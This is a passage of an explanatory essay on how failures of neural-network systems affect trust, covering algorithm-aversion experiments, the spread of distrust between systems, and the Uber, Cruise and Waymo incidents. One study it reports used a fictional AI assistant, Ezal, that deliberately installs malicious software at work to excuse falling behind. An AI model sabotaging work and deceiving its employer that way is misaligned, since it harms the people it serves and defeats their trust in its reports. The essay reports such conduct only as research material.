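20 × 2.72 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 79 metres

The distance is 421 metres with the longest average in the review. A detector that recognises an unfamiliar obstacle 50 metres away would therefore help an automatic brake but would alert the average driver too late.

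*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover is safe, because it also matters how well the driver understands the situation. A driver who looks up from a phone may take the wheel within a second but steer towards the wrong lane. With systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, many takeovers happen without a request from the system. If the system gives no warning of a failure, the driver has to notice it.

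If nobody can take over in time, the system has to act on its own. Slowing down suited Pomerleau's van on a quiet road, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway whenever a scene looks strange may be hit from behind. Pulling over requires finding a clear space at the roadside, possibly with the same network that has just failed to recognise the scene. A car maker can prepare for this with a separate radar or a simpler backup program, but the backup is no help if it fails for the same reason as the main system, as Ariane 5's backup unit did.

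## How does seeing a failure change people's trust, in that system and in others?

A driver who has had to grab the wheel must decide whether to switch the system on again, and may also start to doubt other cars or AI in general. The argument about trust depends on both reactions, but psychologists have mostly tested them separately. Much of their evidence comes from simple statistical programs or short news stories, so it applies only indirectly to neural networks, though some recent experiments have used real chatbots.

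### Losing trust and regaining it

John Lee, who later wrote the review of trust with See, describes four of the older experiments on a simulated, partly automated pasteurisation plant in his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators could leave the work to automatic controllers or do it by hand. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual skill, both of which can affect whether they use the controllers.

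Researchers used records from such plants to work out how trust changes over time, and called the result a "trust transfer function". A simplified version is

trust now = a × trust before + b × performance − c × size of fault

The number a sets how strongly trust depends on its previous value. Suppose a is 0.6, good performance adds 3.2 points each round, and trust has settled at 8 out of 10. A fault that removes 3 points lowers it to 0.6 × 8 + 3.2 − 3 = 5. If the plant then runs well, trust climbs to 6.2, 6.9 and 7.4 over the next three rounds. These numbers are invented, but the gradual recovery matches what Lee and See describe in their review. Most of the studies below measure trust only once, within minutes of a failure, so they cannot show how much of the loss would last.

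In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators tended to use automation they trusted and to do the job by hand when they distrusted it. Trust ratings therefore predicted behaviour fairly well in this setting, where operators were free to switch. They will be less useful for predicting the behaviour of a nurse whose clinic has already chosen the software.

Muir and Moray had also expected an operator's trust to rest first on the machine's predictability, then on its dependability, and only later on faith. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, their results suggested the opposite order, with faith coming first. Later results from a similar plant pointed to dependability as the main factor, so the order is unsettled. If people do begin with faith, their first experience of a failure contradicts a belief that was not based on experience.

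### Abandoning the better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies testing whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes was one of the causes.

In the first study, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and estimated the percentile at which each student later ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own next ten forecasts or the model's,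 earning a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

The model's forecasts paid an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. Their confidence in it was about 2.5 or 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.1 among the others. Seeing their own errors, which were larger on average, did not clearly change their confidence in themselves.

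Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, used US states instead of students, and participants ranked the states by their number of departing air passengers. People's average error was nearly twice the model's, yet seeing the model's results still made them less likely to bet on it. In another study, people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, and seeing the model's results had the same effect. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study this difference could have been due to chance.

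The loss of confidence was not itself a mistake. In the larger airline study, participants estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right:

| Forecaster | Estimate by people who had seen no forecasts | Estimate by people who had seen this forecaster's results | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Participants themselves | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

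People had expected far too much of the model. Seeing its results brought their estimate closer to the truth, though it was still more than twice the true figure. They still expected the model to do better than they would, but many made the mistake of betting on themselves anyway. Among participants who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

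That gap of eight points is fairly small, and most of these people still chose the model. The effect was much larger in the admissions study, where the published test results imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing the model's forecasts and rejecting it, compared with about 0.15 in the larger airline study. This may be because the model's advantage in accuracy was much greater in the airline task. The studies also differed in other ways, since one recruited people at a university laboratory and paid them for ten forecasts, while the other recruited online workers and paid them for one. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that a clear advantage in accuracy limits the loss of trust.

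*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. These results conflict less with the airline studies than the papers' titles suggest, because participants in the airline studies also had more confidence in the model than in themselves before they saw it perform. In these experiments, people mostly acquired algorithm aversion by watching an algorithm make mistakes.

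People's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake can be reduced. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report from three studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A doctor who would otherwise stop using a neural network after a mistake might therefore keep using it if allowed to adjust its estimates.

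None of these models was a neural network, and none of their errors was a brittle failure. Nobody can forecast a student's career exactly, so the model was often off by 20 percentiles or more in ordinary use. Brittle failures are rarer and stranger, and people may not see them. In the 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see, as when a patient never sees the software a doctor uses. If so, a network that fails silently could keep its users' trust longer than a program that stops with an error message, even if the network's failures do more harm.

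### Mistakes that a person would not make

A brittle failure can look absurd to people who see it, as when a network mistook a school bus on its side for a snowplow. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that such mistakes reduce trust more than ordinary ones because people judge AI as they would judge a person. Someone who cannot add two small numbers is probably bad at mathematics in general, but a machine that fails an easy problem may still be good at hard ones.

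To test this, they gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to ordinary people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people averaged 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Other participants then predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a hard problem. After seeing how it had done on a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people, they predicted again.

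In this experiment, participants lowered their predictions more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. This effect was about twice as large when they were predicting another person's answers. The share of people who got a problem wrong was about 68 percentage points higher for the hard problems than for the easy ones. By the published estimate, a difference of that size made the fall in predictions about 5 points larger for ChatGPT and about 11 points larger for another person.

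Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. It is usually helpful but sometimes misunderstands what a parent wants. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Answers about where to install the seat or the best brand of baby food would both be useless, but a person might plausibly make only the first mistake. The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which parents rated Dewey's answers equally useless but found one much more reasonable than the other. They showed the reasonable errors to 451 current or expecting parents and the unreasonable ones to 454 others.

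Trust fell 75% more after unreasonable errors than after reasonable ones. At the end, participants could take a link to the chatbot, Dewey, or a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Later, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. Most studies of trust don't measure real behaviour like this, but those shares amount to only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

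A later experiment did not find the same penalty when people had money at stake. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans each watched an AI tool make ten attempts at drawing diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

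The bidding rules gave people a reason to be honest. After each bid, the computer picked a price at random. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid that price and used the tool. Otherwise they paid nothing and did not use it. Someone who cares only about average winnings and thinks the tool will succeed with probability p should therefore bid

bid = p × $0.50

A lower bid risks missing a good deal, and a higher one risks paying more than the chance is worth.

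| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Implied chance of success | Success rate seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

People bid less when the tool had made more errors, but the drop was mild. The tool's record worsened by 40 percentage points between the first row and the last, while the chance of success implied by their bids fell by only 12. The main sign of distrust was in the first row, where people who had seen nine successes in ten bid as if the tool would fail nearly half the time. Some of that caution was reasonable, since participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have disliked taking risks. Another recent experiment, *When Errors Cut Both Ways* (Su, 2026), measured trust three times while people classified restaurant reviews with an AI's help. Trust fell further when the AI made more errors,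 but the differences were not statistically significant.

People bid about the same whether they had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams ($0.23 on average) or complex ones ($0.25). The gap could easily be chance, but the data are also consistent with a penalty of about three cents for failing on simple diagrams, which is roughly how much two more errors lowered bids. Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, so they may have affected opinions without affecting what people would pay.

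Anthis and colleagues suggest that when a tool's abilities are uneven, it matters whether the pattern of errors matches what people expect and how clearly they can see it. A calculator, unlike a person, multiplies huge numbers instantly but cannot hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do. In the diagram experiment, the attempts ran roughly from simplest to most complex or the reverse, so participants could notice a pattern of failure on simple diagrams about as easily as one on complex diagrams. If predictability is what people care about, the two patterns should have reduced trust by about the same amount, and they did.

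The parenting experiment also fits this explanation, because a parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food can't predict when this will happen again. But the two experiments also differed in the task, the kind of error and the measure of trust, so they don't prove that predictability explains the different results. A direct test would make the errors harder to predict without changing their number. Anthis and colleagues propose such a test, and expect unclear error patterns to reduce reliance more than patterns that are merely unexpected.

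Real networks' failures are often of the unclear kind. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, most models failed one version of a question but could answer three others that looked equally easy. If Anthis and colleagues are right, such failures are a problem more because nobody can tell where the next one will be than because no person would make them.

People who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors if the errors had been on simple diagrams, while people who followed AI more closely did not. The researchers found this only by searching through subgroups, though it remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. It suggests that odd mistakes may damage trust most among people who are new to AI, as nearly everyone was when the first deep networks reached the market.

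### From one system to another

Distrust can slow deployment as a whole only if it spreads beyond the system that failed. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the largest set of experiments on this, 13 studies, mostly about government services, with 3,724 participants in all.

In the first study, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care were cut from 56 to 32. Half of them read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the original report, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Similar studies used stories about welfare payments in Britain and wrongful accusations of fraud in Michigan. One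 of them recruited people who worked or had trained in technology, and they responded much like everyone else.

The difference in these three studies was about 0.35 standard deviations, or about a third of the typical spread in people's answers. A randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would expect more errors than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

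Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as all alike. In one study, 502 participants rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing such work were to each other. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 for similarity, and people scored 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected errors. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question test, did not change the effect.

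To try to remove this effect, the researchers told some participants that different states hired different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. Their rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the ratings of about 4.4 for a person. This is evidence that the effect did not come from a general dislike of algorithms, which the information should not have changed. But these participants read an emphatic statement that it would be hard even to put the algorithms in one group, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

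In another study, Longoni and colleagues told people that an official in the second state would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. People expected 4.30 errors, compared with 5.39 when an algorithm worked alone. The researchers conclude that human oversight stops distrust from spreading. Another possible explanation is that people expected the official to catch mistakes, in which case their opinion of the algorithm need not have changed.

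A more basic weakness of the experiments as evidence of spillover is that every participant read about a failure. Without a group that read about a success, or about nothing, we cannot tell how much the story changed people's opinions of the second algorithm. They may already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes than officials. In some of the studies, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong. This gave participants a common starting point, but their expectations may still have differed.

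*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the missing comparison. In one of its two experiments, 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal, who was either an AI or a human. Ezal either deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software and did the job. Participants then rated how likely AIs and humans in general were to do various immoral things.

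People who read about the harmful AI rated how likely AIs in general were to behave immorally at an average of 3.61 out of 7, compared with 2.51 among those who read about the harmless one. Ratings of humans barely differed between the two groups, at 4.15 and 4.05. The rating of the AI itself, called Ezal, was 2.79 points higher among those who read about the harmful version, so about two-fifths of the effect carried over to AIs in general. Even after reading about the harmful AI, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally.

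The contrast with humans depended on how broad a group people were judging. In the other experiment, with 720 people, participants rated only chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. Distrust spread in both cases, and the difference was not significant. This makes sense, because people have met many humans and are unlikely to change their view of all of them because of one, but they may know little about personal assistants and just as little about AI. If so, the spread of distrust in the first experiment reflects inexperience as much as any special standard for machines, and it could weaken as people get to know more systems.

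Sabotage also differs from a brittle mistake. A network that misreads a foggy road has no plan to harm anyone, so people may judge it less severely or generalise from it less. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four newer experiments on ordinary errors. Dai, Wang and colleagues again found that people generalised more from an AI's errors than from comparable human ones. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. Participants in the 2015 forecasting studies also rated people as much better than the model at learning from mistakes.

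The two explanations, which could both be true, suggest different remedies. If people distrust other systems because all AI seems alike, a company should explain how its network differs from the one that failed. If they distrust them because AI seems unable to learn, the company should show that it has retrained the network and that the mistake no longer happens.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes reading stories, often paid about 35 cents. Longoni and colleagues asked participants whether they would apply for disability benefits if they needed them. People were slightly less willing to apply if an algorithm did the calculations than if a person did (3.15 against 2.63, on a scale where 7 means unlikely to apply), but most answers were still on the willing side. Someone who needs the money might apply either way. The stories also mostly used the terms "algorithm"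 or "automated system". Participants in one study also read that deciding in this way is called artificial intelligence, and those in another read about a language-processing algorithm, but neither group was told that a neural network had failed.

The studies also provide little evidence about whether distrust spreads between very different systems. In most of those by Longoni and colleagues, the second algorithm did the same job as the first in another place, so the two were much more alike than a welfare program and a self-driving car. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026) reports that researchers know little about how trust carries over between tasks even within a single AI. The experiments are decent evidence that distrust spreads between systems that seem similar, but weak evidence that one failure would make people distrust neural networks in general.

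### When it makes sense for distrust to spread

Spillover is a mistake only if the other systems are in fact no more likely to fail. Suppose that half of all systems are good and fail once in 100 uses, while the other half are poor and fail once in ten. Before anyone has tried system A, its expected failure rate is 5.5%. If it fails the first time someone uses it, the probability that it is a poor one rises from 50% to

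0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%

and its expected failure rate rises to 9.2%. What this means for system B depends on how closely the two are related. Let s be the probability that B has the same quality as A because they share a supplier, a method or training data. Otherwise B's quality has nothing to do with A's. Then

expected failure rate of B = 5.5% + s × 3.7%

If s is 0, A's failure gives no reason to distrust B. If s is 0.5, B's expected rate rises to 7.3%, and if s is 1, it matches A's. People who don't know how two systems are related have to guess s, and people in the experiments seem to guess a high value.

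That was probably wrong for the benefit programs in the news stories. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy their systems from various contractors or build their own, so the systems are unlikely to resemble each other. But a high guess is more reasonable for many of today's AI products. Companies often take the same large model and train it further for their own purposes, and any defect in the original can pass to every product based on it.

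Models from different companies may also make similar mistakes. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The best models agreed on wrong answers more than weaker ones did. The 60% figure does not measure how often two models fail together, but it is a reason to doubt that one company's model will catch another's mistakes.

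Shared errors can harm a person more than frequent ones. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) gives the example of a job applicant, whose chances depend on the hiring algorithms of all the employers they apply to. Suppose ten employers use models that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. All ten would reject only one good applicant in ten billion if the models' errors were independent, but one in ten if every employer used the same model. In the second case, an applicant rejected by one employer would be right to expect little from the others.

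Two neural networks built for the same task can differ greatly in how reliable they are. CLIP and ResNet-101 did equally well on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but CLIP was right more than twice as often on the oddly posed objects of ObjectNet. Someone who refused to use CLIP because they had seen ResNet-101 fail on an upside-down chair would have been mistaken. People who judge current models by a failure they saw years ago make the same mistake. One system's failure is a better reason to distrust another when the two share something that makes them fail alike, such as a base model or training data, though users can rarely see whether they do.

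### Trusting a system too much

People also generalise too far from success. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, note that people who see a language model write poems and answer intricate questions understandably assume that it won't fail at simple arithmetic. Researchers have tried to correct this by identifying the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong and teaching users to recognise them, with only partial success so far. This is a problem for any plan to preserve trust by making failures predictable, because users first have to learn when to expect them.

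Participants in the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux were overconfident in the same way. When asked how likely ChatGPT was to solve a given problem, they answered exactly 100% in 43% of cases, compared with 14% when asked about a randomly chosen person. They overestimated ChatGPT on problems that people find easy and underestimated it on the hard ones.

Experience did not always correct this. In a further experiment, 117 people spent 60 rounds giving mathematics problems to either a human or an AI and seeing whether the answer was correct. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. Using humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones was the best plan, and would get 72% right on an equal mix, compared with 66% for using the AI throughout. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants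 ended up using it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", only 15% did, and the share who found the best plan rose from 55% to 73%. Making a machine seem human may encourage people to use it for tasks that humans do better, as well as to take its odd mistakes too seriously.

The danger with automation that runs for long periods is that people stop watching it. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Monitoring less is sensible up to a point, because checking a reliable machine wastes effort, but it can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose a system fails once in 100 trips and its driver catches 95% of the failures. One trip in 2,000 then ends in an uncaught failure. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, but the driver relaxes and catches only half of the failures, the rate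 of uncaught failures is still one in 2,000.

Drivers can't easily tell when it is safe to relax with a brittle network, because a thousand commutes on dry roads without a failure are little evidence of how it will drive in snow. Pomerleau's van would have given a passenger good reason to trust it on the way out, with the ditch on its right, and then swerved across the road on the way back, with the ditch on its left. After a year of smooth trips, a driver is likely to be watching less closely than at the start, and to be more surprised by such a failure.

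## Have public crashes slowed the deployment of neural-network systems?

Self-driving cars are the best test of whether failures slow deployment, because their crashes happen in public, companies must report them to the federal government, and state permits show which companies may drive where. Uber, Cruise and Waymo each cut back their driving after a failure that made national news, in 2018, 2023 and 2026 respectively. But the argument about trust holds only if companies that had no part in the failure also had to cut back.

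### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, lists how the system classified her in the last seconds:

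| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
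| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Radar detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away, which left ample room to stop. By 2018 companies usually used neural networks to classify objects, so the changing labels were probably a network's mistakes. But the wrong labels need not have been fatal, because the system kept detecting her until the crash. Uber's engineers had designed it to discard an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so each time the label changed, the system treated her as stationary, although she was walking towards the car's lane. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it assumed she would travel along her own lane. The design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

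The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car was about 22 metres from her, moving at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Police estimated that it could slow by about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so to stop it needed

19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Even allowing for the moment brakes take to work, the car would have missed Herzberg or hit her at a much lower speed if it had braked hard immediately. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, and stopping at that rate would have taken 27 metres. If braking within the cap could not prevent a collision, the system was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. Because Uber worried about false alarms, the system also delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, and it did not warn the operator during that second. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph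 (63 km/h).

The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

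The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so experience suggested that nothing would happen. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. A network's unstable labels probably started the sequence, but it became deadly mostly because of ordinary engineering and management failures.

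After the crash in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, Uber suspended testing in Arizona, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. Two months later it left Arizona and cut about 300 jobs there, as KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported. Investors continued to fund self-driving cars. The Japanese firm SoftBank announced a $2.25 billion investment in Cruise in May 2018, and a year after the crash Toyota, Denso and SoftBank agreed to put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit. Arizona also continued to allow tests on its roads, and in late 2019 the NTSB was still criticising the state for having no safety-focused approval process for them. In 2020 Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, according to CBS News.

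### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it would normally be sensible to clear the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs but that the system had neither classified nor tracked them. A person under the car is far from ordinary training data, so this looks more like a brittle failure of perception than the Tempe crash does. Still, the decision to move was a design choice. A car designed to stay put whenever it could not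 identify what it had hit would not have dragged her, though it would sometimes block traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that at their first meeting, Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged a pedestrian. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000. The DMV might have acted differently if Cruise had been candid, so the suspension is weak evidence about how regulators respond to a network's mistake alone.

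Such orders were rare. An undated California State Assembly paper counted only two DMV actions against makers of self-driving vehicles since the state first allowed the vehicles. Many smaller failures also go uncounted, unlike serious crashes, which are public. The same paper quotes a warning that reports of cars stopping unexpectedly in San Francisco streets probably captured only a fraction of the total, since most stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice.

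Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. Much of that competition came from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In March 2024, five months after the crash, California allowed Waymo to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. Waymo raised $5.6 billion that October. Any distrust of Cruise that spread to Waymo did not stop the state from approving the expansion or investors from funding the company.

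### Waymo in 2026

In mid-2026, while Waymo was still preparing to open in San Diego, it carried passengers in five cities. By November 2026 it operated in 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). It had offered freeway trips since November 2025, in five of those areas.

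On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It began gradually restoring the rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

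On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless driving on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after corrections made in response to the May incidents. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order covers only California, but Waymo again stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere.

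The public statements do not identify which part of the software failed, so it is hard to say how much a neural network was to blame. The pattern fits brittle failure, though a faulty map or a badly written rule could also produce it. Construction crews move lanes and close roads that a car has driven many times, and eWeek lists earlier trouble with flooded roads, school buses and a blackout that disabled San Francisco's traffic signals. The problem also returned after a recall, which suggests that the repair covered some closures but not others.

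Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, gives the company's figures for 270 million driverless miles up to June. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers in similar conditions.

Both the company and the DMV can be right. A crash rate includes only collisions, so three cars that enter a closure without hitting anything don't raise it. An average over 270 million miles is also weak evidence about one rare situation, especially on freeways, where Waymo had carried passengers for only about half a year before the May pause.

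The figures are Waymo's own. Outsiders can check its crash count against reports to the federal government, but the human crash rate is harder to check because people often don't report minor crashes. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. This supports Waymo's case with a different kind of data, but it isn't independent either, since Waymo's researchers took part.

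Waymo's 270 million miles are also too few to settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average about three over that distance. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo's software keeps changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about today's cars. He told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. One order of magnitude means 90% fewer crashes, and Waymo's figures show a reduction that large for serious injuries but not for injuries in general.

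California still allows driverless vehicles but has added penalties for traffic violations. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes rules that took effect in July 2026, which let police give a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Repeated or severe violations can lead to penalties up to the loss of the company's permit. The same rules also allow more testing of driverless trucks, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The freeway order was similarly limited, since Waymo could still provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

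### What the polls can show

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The table omits 2020 and 2026.

| Poll | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after Tempe | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024, after the Cruise crash | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

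The rise after Tempe, reported in Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), was probably real. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the 2025 poll a margin of error of 4.4 points. If two polls each have that margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(4.4² + 4.4²) ≈ 6.2 points

The 10-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance if the earlier polls were about as precise, but the 5-point fall from 2024 to 2025 could easily be.

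The polls cannot show that the Tempe crash caused the rise. AAA phoned 1,014 adults in early April 2018 (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). By then a Tesla driver had also died in a crash while using Autopilot, and both deaths had been in the news for days. A stronger test would need a comparison, such as the change in fear of an unrelated new technology over the same months. If that fear had risen by 6 points, the crashes could plausibly account for only 4 of the 10 points.

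The rest of the series is also a reason for caution, because it shows large changes in opinion without a crash like the one in Tempe. Part of the change after Tempe may therefore have had other causes. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023, which surprised AAA, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. That rise, the largest in the table, came months before the Cruise crash, and the first poll after the crash showed slightly less fear.

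In 2024, 24% of the drivers surveyed were unsure about self-driving cars, according to Teslarati's *Two-thirds of drivers are ‘afraid’ of self-driving cars*. Between 2022 and 2024, the share who were afraid rose by 11 points, but the share who would trust the car fell by only 6, from 15% to 9%, so much of the new fear seems to have come from people who had been unsure. Trust rose back to 13% in 2025, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

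A separate survey of about 2,000 people a year is more useful for judging whether distrust spreads. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that trust in self-driving cars and comfort with robotaxis both fell over the period. But trust rose in systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises, and so did comfort with fully automated trains. Many of the supervised driving systems also use neural networks, so drivers did not come to distrust everything that contains one. In 2025, 81% of drivers were very worried about a malfunction in a fully self-driving car, compared with 47% for a supervised one.

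The Foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped these views. That is plausible, but the Foundation did not test it. It also followed 316 drivers who answered in both an early and a late year. Of those who first preferred a car that drives itself anywhere, 57% later chose less automation. This does not necessarily show disillusionment, because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down, and about half of those who started at the bottom moved up.

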